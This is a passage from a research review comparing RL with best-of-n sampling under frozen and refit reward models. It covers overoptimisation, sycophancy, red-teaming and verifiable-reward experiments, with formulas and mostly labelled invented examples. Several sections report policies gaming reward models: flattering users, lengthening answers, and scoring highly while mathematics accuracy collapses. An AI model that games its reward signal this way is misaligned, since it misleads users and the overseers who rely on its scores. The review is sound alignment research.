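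| Touvron and colleagues: successive versions, with PPO last | No across versions; not established for V5 before and after PPO | Weekly comparisons of the latest models' answers, plus public data | Meta's reward models, then GPT-4 | The pipeline improved the assistant; PPO's share is unknown |
| Nakano and colleagues: best-of-64 and RL | Yes | Mainly behaviour-cloning and best-of-n answers | Human contractors | Best-of-64 did better under a reward model that may suit it |
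| Menick and colleagues: RL and supervised models, both with reranking | Not established | The best current models in each round | Human raters | They agree with WebGPT about RL under reranking |
| Glaese and colleagues: RL-trained Sparrow and reranking alone | Not established | Successive policies, including RL policies | Human raters | RL may add to reranking; newer reward models may explain part of the gain |

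## What happens when both methods optimise the same frozen reward model

WebGPT's best-of-64 answers beat its RL model's answers under one reward model, but that comparison covers only one value of n and one RL policy. A fuller test would run both methods at many strengths against a frozen reward model and measure the true quality of the answers at each. Human raters are too expensive for that, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead.

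### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

The experiment treated the scores of one reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth. This was a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-following model. The experiment then had three steps.

1. A starting policy, which had learned from human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model marked the answer it scored higher. This gave 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing.
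2. They trained proxy reward models on the comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and froze them.
3. They optimised the policy against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The main runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. PPO had no KL penalty except in one set of runs that tested the penalty's effect. The proxies were trained on answers the policy gave before optimisation. This should favour best-of-n if the coverage argument is right.

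Gao and colleagues then looked for formulas that would predict the gold score from $d$, the square root of the KL distance. They settled on

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the starting policy scores zero. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the answers improve at first and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation pulls them back. They fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

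Both curves rise and then fall, but RL's falls more slowly. Best-of-n peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that $d$, which is four times the KL distance at the peak. RL peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that $d$, or about 7.4 times the KL distance at the peak. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$ under both methods, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

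RL moved much further from the starting policy in KL distance than best-of-n did, both to achieve a given improvement and to reach the point where quality fell. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its KL distance grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step changes the policy from the previous step, and without a KL penalty the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

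The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score rather than KL. RL initially needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. So in this experiment the choice of optimiser affected the gold score even though both methods used the same frozen reward model, and RL did better when each method was at its best setting.

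Gao and colleagues also separate two ways in which a proxy can mislead. The first is noise. If the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then the gold score rises by only half a point on average for every point gained on the proxy. It keeps rising, though, with either method. The second is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and on these the proxy and gold scores are no longer correlated. Gao and colleagues expect this second problem to explain most of the eventual fall in the gold score.

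### Matching on KL distance or on proxy score

The two formulas show why equal KL distance is a poor basis for comparing the methods. The table uses invented coefficients, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for RL.

| KL distance | Approximate n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 nats | 147 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
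| 9 nats | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 33 nats | out of reach | – | 1.15 |

Best-of-n is better when the two methods are compared at a KL distance of 4 nats, and RL is better at 9 nats. RL has the higher peak, but reaches it at about eight times the KL distance at which best-of-n peaks. All of these rows are correct, but they make different comparisons, so a paper that reports only one can favour either method, depending on which row it reports.

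Gao and colleagues advise against using KL distance to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy's KL distance can increase a lot without changing its reward, for example when it switches to synonyms, and a targeted change that adds little KL distance can alter its behaviour a great deal. KL distance still works for comparing runs of the same method.

Proxy score is a better basis for comparison because both methods try to raise it, but matching on it requires a shared reward model. Even then, a researcher should report the whole curve of gold score against proxy score. RL had lower gold scores than best-of-n at low proxy scores but reached a higher peak, so a single matched point would again have shown only part of the result.

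In these runs, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL distance but didn't improve the gold score at that distance. The penalty would therefore make a policy look worse in a comparison matched on proxy score, but no different in one matched on KL distance. It affected the gold score much as stopping training early would, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on PPO's settings, which they mostly left at their defaults.

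The gold standard is also a limitation because it is itself a reward model. It may share some errors with the proxies, and any rater bias it learned counts as true quality. If InstructGPT's raters liked flattery, a policy that flatters would get a high gold score. The experiment measures how each method exploits a reward model's mistakes in predicting its labels, but it can't show whether RL or best-of-n is more likely to exploit the raters' own mistakes.

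### The same remedy under both methods

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and tested whether several frozen reward models together are harder to exploit than one. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their gold model 7 billion. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons of the starting policy's answers, changing only the random seed, and combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

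Suppose the five proxies give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and give another answer 2.5 each. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, although four of the five proxies score the second higher. Using the lowest score instead ranks the second answer higher, 2.5 to 2. The disagreement penalty also ranks the second answer higher. With half the variance subtracted from the mean, as in the best-of-n runs, the first answer drops to 1 and the second stays at 2.5.

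Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the experiment to imitate disagreement among human raters. With either of the two cautious scores, best-of-n showed no overoptimisation on clean or noisy labels, even at 12,500 drafts per prompt. Its final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. With the plain mean, best-of-n still overoptimised on noisy labels.

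For PPO, the same cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

The two methods most likely responded differently to the same signal because PPO moved further from the starting policy. Best-of-12,500 is about 8.4 nats away, while PPO runs could exceed 100 nats, though Coste and colleagues calculated the two distances differently. The five proxies had also learned from the same comparisons, so they probably shared the errors caused by gaps in that data. PPO may have moved far enough to exploit those shared errors, while best-of-n may not have. If so, best-of-n did better here because it optimised less strongly, which a developer could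 also achieve by stopping PPO early.

### People as the judges

The two experiments above used a model's scores as the ground truth. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge the answers instead. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 demonstrations, collected comparisons of its answers to another 10,000 instructions, and trained a reward model on those comparisons. PPO, best-of-1024 and expert iteration (their name for training on best-of-n outputs) all started from the fine-tuned model and used that reward model. They did this twice, once with human labels and once with labels from language models prompted to imitate human raters. The score is how often judges preferred a method's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

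| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

PPO came out ahead in both columns. With human labels, it led best-of-1024 by 4.4 points. Each win rate has an error of about 1.7 points, so the difference has an error of about 2.5 points if the two are independent, and the lead is only suggestive. Drawing more samples might not have helped best-of-n. Best-of-16 scored 51%, about the same as best-of-1024, which used 64 times as many samples, and Dubois and colleagues saw win rates fall when either method optimised the reward too far. These results agree with Gao and colleagues' finding that RL reaches a higher peak than best-of-n.

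Length may account for some of PPO's lead. Answers averaged 278 characters from the starting policy, 570 from best-of-16 and about 637 from PPO. The crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers. If the reward model learned that preference, both methods exploited it, PPO more than best-of-16.

More important for the dispute, they also found that best-of-1024 was much better than PPO when a single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the labels and judged the answers. Neither method overoptimised in that setting. GPT-4's labels were far more consistent than people's. The simulated raters in the table were designed to disagree with one another, and 25% of their training labels were flipped. Using these raters reproduced both the overoptimisation and the human ranking of the methods. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse and so easier to overoptimise.

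These comparisons are fair because both methods shared a reward model within each comparison, but which method came out ahead was reversed between them. The judge changed along with the labels, so the reward model may not fully explain the reversal, but we would expect such a reversal if the optimiser effect depends on the reward model.

### Variety and unfamiliar prompts

Average quality can hide the faults that critics of RL worry about. Kirk and colleagues, whose diversity results are the strongest evidence against RL, also tested how well each method performs on prompts unlike those in training. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred best-of-16 to PPO and PPO to the supervised model, and the ranking was the same when the models summarised news articles. On general instructions, PPO beat best-of-16 on every test set. Its advantage over the supervised model held up best on the hardest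 set, where each instruction contains several steps.

For summaries, Kirk and colleagues trained their reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI researchers had gathered for an earlier project, so the answers compared didn't come from the policy they were testing. For instructions, they used AlpacaFarm's published models, whose reward model had been trained on the supervised starting policy's own answers. According to the coverage argument, best-of-n should do relatively better on instructions, but it did worse. This doesn't refute the argument, because the tasks differ in many other ways and Kirk and colleagues didn't investigate the reversal. Still, coverage evidently isn't always the deciding factor.

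The results on news articles also show that best-of-n can only return answers that the starting policy writes, however well the reward model works on new prompts. The reward model's choices matched people's on 75.8% of the Reddit comparisons and 71.6% of the news ones, a small drop given that people agree less about news summaries. Yet best-of-16's performance fell by as much as the supervised model's. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the drafts had become worse, while the reward model's choices among them had not.

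When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, the summaries got worse and those for a single post became less varied, even though a stronger penalty holds the RL policy closer to a starting policy with more varied answers. The loss of variety therefore doesn't depend only on how far PPO has moved the policy, which makes it harder to dismiss as an effect of unequal optimisation.

### Sycophancy

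Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-n reduced errors on misattributed poems, while RL increased them. Best-of-n, with up to 32 drafts, also made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer to a factual question. During Claude 2's RL training, the model more often changed its feedback on an argument to suit the user's opinion of it. Both methods used the same preference model, trained partly on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and partly on AI judgements of harmlessness, but they started from different policies.

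*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) includes a small comparison of RL and best-of-n that uses the same starting model, OpenChat-3.5, and the same reward model, Starling-RM. The RL model was Starling-LM, which its developers had trained from OpenChat-3.5 using Starling-RM; both models are public. Starling-LM gave marginally more sycophantic feedback than OpenChat-3.5, while best-of-n from OpenChat-3.5 gave clearly less sycophantic feedback as n grew. The paper describes these experiments as preliminary, but the directions match those in Sharma and colleagues' poem test.

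An invented example offers an alternative to the explanation that RL adds sycophancy of its own. A user states a false belief. The starting policy corrects the user in 80% of its answers, and the reward model scores these 1. It agrees clumsily in 18%, which score 0, and in the other 2% it agrees so eloquently that the answers score 5. The starting policy is therefore sycophantic 20% of the time.

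Best-of-4 returns a sycophantic answer only if at least one draft is eloquent or all four are clumsy, which happens about 8% of the time. The ideal RL policy with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the eloquent answers' share by $e^5$ before rescaling, and is sycophantic 59% of the time. The same reward model therefore makes best-of-4 less sycophantic and RL more so. This difference arises only because four drafts rarely include one of the eloquent answers that the reward model overrates. With 45 drafts, best-of-n is sycophantic 60% of the time, about as often as RL.

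Sharma and colleagues compared the methods using at most 32 drafts, so their best-of-n may also have been too weak to find the answers that RL found. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that more drafts increase sycophancy on exactly the prompts where agreement tends to score higher. To decide between the explanations, a researcher would have to plot sycophancy against proxy score for both methods, starting from the same policy.

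### Red-teaming and evasive answers

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models, without telling them which model they were talking to. One model used best-of-16, ranked by a preference model, and showed the attacker the best two drafts to compare. Another was trained by RL with the same preference model. Both started from a model prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. The harmlessness comparisons used to train the preference model came from attacks on the 52-billion-parameter version of that prompted model.

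Ganguli and colleagues expected the two methods to behave "similarly (but not exactly)", but the best-of-16 models were the hardest to attack at all three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The RL models became significantly harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the best-of-16 models. By this measure, best-of-n made better use of the shared preference model, at least at the optimisation strengths Anthropic chose.

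The best-of-16 models tended to avoid harm by being evasive. Anthropic's early RL policies had much the same fault, which Bai and colleagues traced to the red-teaming labels. Since evasiveness appeared both with and without RL, the labels are a more plausible cause than RL, and switching to best-of-n wouldn't have removed it. The early RL policies may have used a different version of the preference model, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a rare case where both methods produced a similar fault.

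### Why the two methods should resemble each other in theory

Ganguli and colleagues' expectation has a mathematical basis. The weight that best-of-n gives each answer, $nU^{n-1}$, depends only on the answer's rank $U$, from 0 to 1, and can also be written as

$$nU^{n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log U}$$

After rescaling, this matches the ideal RL policy's weight, $e^{r/\beta}$, if the reward $r$ is $\log U$ and $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. So best-of-n exactly solves an RL problem with a KL penalty in which each answer's reward is the logarithm of its rank among the starting policy's answers. For best-of-16, $\beta$ is 1/15.

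With the reward model's raw scores, best-of-n matches ideal RL only approximately, and how closely depends on the distribution of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal RL policy at a KL distance of $K$ nats raises the average score by $\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-16, at 1.84 nats, raises it by 1.77, compared with 1.92 for ideal RL at the same distance. Best-of-1000, at 5.9 nats, raises it by 3.24, compared with 3.44. Best-of-n therefore achieves about 92% of the possible gain in the first case and 94% in the second. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that, under some assumptions, the two methods become equivalent in the limit.

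Anthropic's curves for RL and rejection sampling were both roughly straight when plotted against the square root of the KL distance, as the normal distribution predicts. Bai and colleagues guessed that this straight line might be an upper limit on the reward RL can achieve at a given distance, and for normally distributed scores it is. They also suggested that, as long as the line stays straight, RL may only be concentrating the policy on things it could already do, which is all best-of-n can do.

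The resemblance holds only under certain conditions:

- RL has to come close to its ideal solution, with the KL penalty measured from the starting policy.
- The highest scores can't be extreme outliers, as the eloquent answers were in the sycophancy example.
- Ties between answers have to be rare.
- The researcher has to choose $n$ and $\beta$ so that both methods optimise equally hard.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that PPO often fails the first condition. The ideal RL policy has, by definition, the highest average proxy score possible at a given KL distance. If PPO had come close to that ideal, it would have matched or beaten best-of-n at every distance, yet its proxy score rose far less per nat. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, so the training objective didn't reward PPO for keeping KL low. The theory is therefore a poor guide to what a particular PPO run will produce, though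 it is a good guide to what a given reward model favours.

### Checkers that never change

Much recent RL uses no learned reward model. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead train on the results of a program that checks whether answers are right, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They don't refit the checker to the policy's answers, so RL and best-of-n can share a fixed signal, which is close to the true goal if the tests are thorough.

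Bagirov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on competition problems with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. They then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is fully correct. When a developer can run the same tests before answering, pass@k is also the success rate of best-of-k.

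| Model | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 128 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| After RL | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |

RL raised the success rate of a single attempt and slightly lowered the success rate over 128 attempts. Bagirov and colleagues cite several studies with the same pattern, one of which covers mathematics and visual reasoning as well as code. In the table, best-of-128 from the untrained model solves 54.1% of CodeContests problems, while one attempt from the RL model solves 25.7%. Best-of-128 is far better, but the developer can use it only if they can run 128 attempts and have the tests.

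RL can make a model better with one attempt per problem but worse with 128 if it concentrates on problems the model already solves fairly often. For example, a model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%, so average success on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first problem both before and after RL, but its chance of solving the second falls from 92% to 12%, and the average drops from 96% to 56%. Bagirov and colleagues' model did produce less varied outputs after RL. Huang and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training can drive the probability of good answers towards zero, which is one way this can happen.

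A faulty reward model can't explain this loss, because the checker was the same before and after and didn't favour wrong programs. The loss is the clearest case of an effect caused by the optimiser. It also fits the earlier findings that PPO makes repeated answers to one prompt less varied and that reranking adds little to an RL policy. It isn't direct evidence about sycophancy, where the dispute is about what the reward model favours.

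The form of the reward still affects RL. When the reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, RL made the model worse. The trained model solved 9.2% of CodeContests problems in one attempt and 22.7% in 128 attempts. Best-of-n from the model before RL would have succeeded equally often with either reward, because a fully correct program gets the top score in both.

Not every kind of RL has to lose quality at large n. Standard RL loses the rare correct answers because its objective, the average reward of one answer, does not reward keeping them. Bagirov and colleagues also trained with the expected reward of the best of k answers as the objective. This improved results with many attempts by up to 3.7 percentage points over the other training methods they tried, and it also improved results with fewer attempts.

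## Whether a frozen-reward result carries over to pipelines that refit

If developers refit their reward models, researchers who experiment with a frozen one may blame RL for faults that a working pipeline would have removed. In the invented example of fabricated citations, the RL policy fabricated citations in 80% of answers under the original reward model and almost never after a refit. A researcher who froze the original reward model could correctly report that the RL policy fabricated citations far more often than best-of-16, but would be wrong to predict the same fault in the developer's finished assistant.

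That example assumes a refit that works perfectly. Whether frozen-reward results carry over to real pipelines depends on how much real refits repair.

### What repeated refits achieve in theory

Gao and colleagues extended their RL formula for the gold score, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, to several rounds of refitting. As before, $d$ is the square root of the KL distance. Suppose a developer covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and the distances add, each round covers $d/k$ and gains

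$$\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)$$

Multiplying by $k$ gives the total:

$$R(d) = d\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

Refitting over $k$ rounds therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a KL distance of 10 nats, $d$ is about 3.16 and the gold score with a frozen reward model is 2.80. With five rounds, each round adds 0.66, for a total of 3.31.

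The term $\beta d\log k$ doesn't contain $\alpha$, so Gao and colleagues conclude that refitting doesn't affect the errors that $\alpha$ captures, such as those from random noise in the scores.

The more doubtful assumption is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, because it means the fifth round improves the policy as much as the first. It also multiplies the highest achievable gold score by $k$. With $\alpha = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the values in the earlier invented comparison of RL and best-of-n, the peak rises from 1.15 to 5.75 over five rounds. Real policies have less room to improve with each round. The reward model probably also learns less from the same number of labels in later refits, as Llama 2's increasingly close comparisons suggest.

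The distances may not add either. They add if every round pushes the policy further in the same direction, but a refit may reverse part of the previous round's change, for example by making the policy drop a trick it had learned. In Anthropic's pipeline they don't add, because every RL policy started again from the context-distilled model.

Gao and colleagues didn't test the extended formula. They expect it to fail when $k$ is large, because each round then covers a distance too short for the original formula to hold.

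### Four rounds of refitting in simulation

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated refits using AlpacaFarm's instructions. AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human labels, replaced human raters as the "gold" model. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the preferred answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

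They compared several options for each of three design choices.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the new reward model | The latest round's; all rounds' together; a sample from every round, with the total held constant |
| Reward that PPO optimises | The latest reward model's score; the mean or lowest score from all the reward models so far; the score from one model with their averaged weights |
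| Where the policy starts | The supervised starting policy; the previous round's final policy; a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights |

Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold scores of first-round policies dropped below zero. When the researchers restarted the policy from the supervised model each round, fourth-round policies stayed above zero with all three ways of combining the comparisons. Using all the comparisons together worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

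However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. In each round, the distribution of proxy scores also diverged from that of gold scores once the policy had moved far enough, so even a refit reward model is reliable only over a limited range.

By the fourth round, a reward model trained on all the comparisons had 4,000 labels, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's model, which was also trained on 1,000. This is good evidence that labels on a newer policy's answers can be more useful than the same number of labels on the starting policy's answers.

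The size of the improvement may not carry over to better reward models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If Wolf and colleagues' models had a similar threshold, their first-round reward model was poor and refitting had unusually large room to improve it. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a frozen reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, which would have shown how much additional labels alone could help.

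Combining old and new reward models made little difference with the smaller proxies. With the larger ones, using the old and new models' mean or lowest score gave results close to those from training one reward model on all the comparisons.

The policy's starting point mattered more. Restarting from the supervised policy was the most robust option, but it discards earlier optimisation, which limits how far the policy can improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often overoptimised early and didn't recover. Their mean gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the researchers kept refitting the reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to lost entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform for PPO to find better ones. Mixing the weights led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

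A refit can correct the reward model without undoing the changes RL has already made to the policy. Faults found under a frozen reward model are more likely to persist in a pipeline that continues from its last policy than in one that restarts from the initial policy.

Wolf and colleagues also describe a case where freezing and refitting would be equivalent. A reward model is "performatively stable" if a developer can train a policy against it, collect comparisons of that policy's answers, refit, and get the same reward model. The usual guarantee of fast convergence to a stable reward model doesn't apply to PPO, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the policy it produces.

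PPO was the only optimiser in these experiments, so they didn't test best-of-n with refitting. The results show that refitting helps RL, but not whether it helps RL more than it would help best-of-n. The single gold score also can't show how particular faults, such as flattery, changed.

### More frequent updates and fewer labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four schedules for updating the reward model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 choices between answers. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human raters.

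| Variant | Answers that the simulator compares | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | The reward model is fitted once, before RL |
| Periodic | The previous period's policy's | Every 25,600 choices, both models are retrained from their initial weights on all the data so far |
| Online | Two of the current policy's 16 answers, chosen at random | Both models are adjusted after every 64 choices |
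| Information-directed | The two of 16 answers whose comparison is most uncertain | As in the online variant, with an added model of uncertainty |

The information-directed variant measures uncertainty with 100 small networks attached to the reward model. Each predicts how likely one answer is to beat the other, and the algorithm picks the pair of answers on which the predictions vary most. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, it chose "positive" against "neutral". The least informative pair was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

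All three alternatives had much higher win rates against the starting policy than the offline variant did. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed variant matched offline training on 200,000. This tenfold reduction depends on selecting informative pairs as well as on refitting. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but they get that figure by extrapolating fitted curves far beyond the data.

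Even the difference between the offline and online variants reflects more than refitting. The offline variant trains the policy on random pairs of answers, while the online one also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16. The training signal for an answer is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, and the online variant adds a small positive constant, which the researchers call an "affirmative nudge". Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed unless the researchers lowered the learning rate, which also lowered performance. Updating the reward model every 64 choices was therefore not enough to keep RL stable.

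Offline training needed ten times as many labels as the information-directed variant to reach the same win rate. A poor result for RL under a frozen reward model may therefore be partly due to too few labels, and collecting more might improve it without refitting. However, two policies with the same win rate may still have different faults.

### Reward models that change during RL

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) update the policy and the reward model together on mathematics problems. The reward model uses each problem's reference answer to score the policy's attempts, and GRPO trains the policy on those scores. A rule-based checker then selects one of the policy's correct attempts, and an assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model is trained to score the correct version higher, while the checker and the reference answers stay fixed.

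In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers the checker marked correct were correct. It missed 37% of the correct answers, often because they were in an unexpected format. Because it is reliable when it marks an answer correct, Hong and colleagues use it to choose correct examples for the reward model.

They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in three ways and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics tests.

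| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 38.5% |
| RL with the frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| RL with the rule-based checker | 42.2% |
| RL with the updated reward model (Cooper) | 42.7% |

With the frozen reward model, scores rose nearly to the maximum while the policy's accuracy collapsed. Critics of freezing have this kind of case in mind. A researcher who tested only the frozen reward model might conclude that RL makes models worse at mathematics, although updating the reward model removed the problem.

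The rule-based checker didn't change either, and RL against it worked almost as well as Cooper. Freezing the signal was therefore not enough to cause the collapse. The policy also had to find wrong answers that the signal scored highly. A researcher could have seen that the damage depended on the reward model by running RL under both frozen signals, without refitting anything.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the reward model's weakness. It scored 89.4% on a benchmark before RL and stayed at about 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, even though the updates prevented the collapse. The score probably changed so little because the benchmark contained few answers of the kind that RL had learned to exploit.

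*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method, DIAL. It starts with a reward model trained on off-policy comparisons and keeps adapting it to the current policy's answers during PPO, without changing the original comparisons. The paper reports faster training and better results on an evaluation dataset than PPO with an unadapted reward model.

### Reweighting old labels

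A developer can also refit a reward model without any new answers or labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain it on the original comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$ gets the weight

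$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the new policy is three times as likely to write each answer, the comparison counts nine times as much.

The argument for reweighting applies even with unlimited labels. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly must make some errors, and ordinary training keeps them small on the answers that the starting policy writes most often, which may not be the ones that matter later. Reweighting prioritizes accuracy on the current policy's answers.

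Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise text, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They retrained the proxy reward model after every 100,000 training samples. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with two reweighted refits, averaged over three seeds. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller.

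The reweighting may not explain most of this improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy at the start of each stage instead of from the original policy. In a separate test with one seed, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted refit gave 68.6%, and a second gave 71.7%.

The weights were also nearly equal in practice. Extreme weights make training unstable, so the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001. A comparison with an original weight of $e^{100}$ then counts only about 10% more than one with a weight of 1.

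A researcher could change the KL penalty in the same way while keeping the reward model frozen. Some improvements that look like benefits of refitting may therefore come from better RL settings.

Reweighting also can't supply information about answers that nobody has labelled. If the policy has learned a trick that appears in none of the labelled pairs, reweighting those pairs can't teach the reward model whether people like it.

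### The RL step and the whole pipeline

The dispute about relevance involves two questions. The first is what RL does to a policy under a given reward model, compared with best-of-n, which can be answered with a frozen-reward experiment. A developer deciding whether to stop using RL needs to answer the second, which is whether a pipeline built around RL produces a better assistant than one built around best-of-n when both can refit their reward models.

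A result found with a frozen reward model is likely to carry over to pipelines that refit the model if it comes from raters' own preferences, such as a liking for flattery, or from RL losing rare correct answers under an accurate checker, because refitting corrects neither. A result is less likely to carry over if it comes from answers that the reward model has never seen, so a researcher would have to refit the model and check whether the result still holds.

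The pipeline comparison has to be fair as well. Anthropic's comparison of online RL with best-of-64 gave the newer preference models only to RL. To treat both methods equally, a developer would also ask people to compare best-of-n's answers, refit a second reward model on those comparisons, and use it to select answers in the next round. If $r_k^{\text{RL}}$ and $r_k^{\text{BoN}}$ are the two reward models after $k$ rounds, the comparison is

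$$J(\text{RL}, r_k^{\text{RL}}) - J(\text{BoN}, r_k^{\text{BoN}})$$

with the same number of labels, the same pool of raters and a common gold standard.

Refitting for best-of-n is practical. *Reward Engine* (2026), a method for AI agents that use software tools, tests its reward against counterexamples and repairs it, then keeps it frozen while selecting among candidate outputs. Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting could also work for best-of-n, although they didn't try it. Each answer's weight would be $nU^{n-1}$, so a comparison would count at most $n^2$ times as much as before, or 256 times for best-of-16.

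Best-of-n might even gain more from refitting than RL does. In the earlier invented comparison, RL led best-of-n by 0.99 to 0.75 at a KL distance of 9 nats. If Gao and colleagues' two assumptions are applied to both formulas, five rounds of refitting would raise RL to 1.96 and best-of-n to 2.55. For best-of-n to move further each round, the developer would have to train the policy on the selected answers. The assumptions are also questionable here. Two rounds of best-of-4 under the same ranking are equivalent to best-of-16, which is 1.8 nats from the start, but adding the distances as Gao and colleagues do would give 2.5 nats. The example shows only that RL's lead under a frozen reward model could reverse when the reward model is refit for both methods.

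A fair pipeline comparison still doesn't isolate the RL step, because each method has its own reward model after the first refit. But if the RL pipeline gives better answers, the developer has a reason to use it, whatever the cause.

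## An experiment that separates the optimiser from the reward model

To find out what RL itself does to a policy, a researcher can run RL and best-of-n sampling against several frozen reward models that differ only in which policy wrote the labelled answers. The design below is a proposal, since no published study seems to have done all of this, though some have done parts of it. Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same frozen reward models, Malik and colleagues tried many reward models with both methods, and Wolf and colleagues retrained reward models on newer policies' answers and ran PPO against them.

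### Training three reward models

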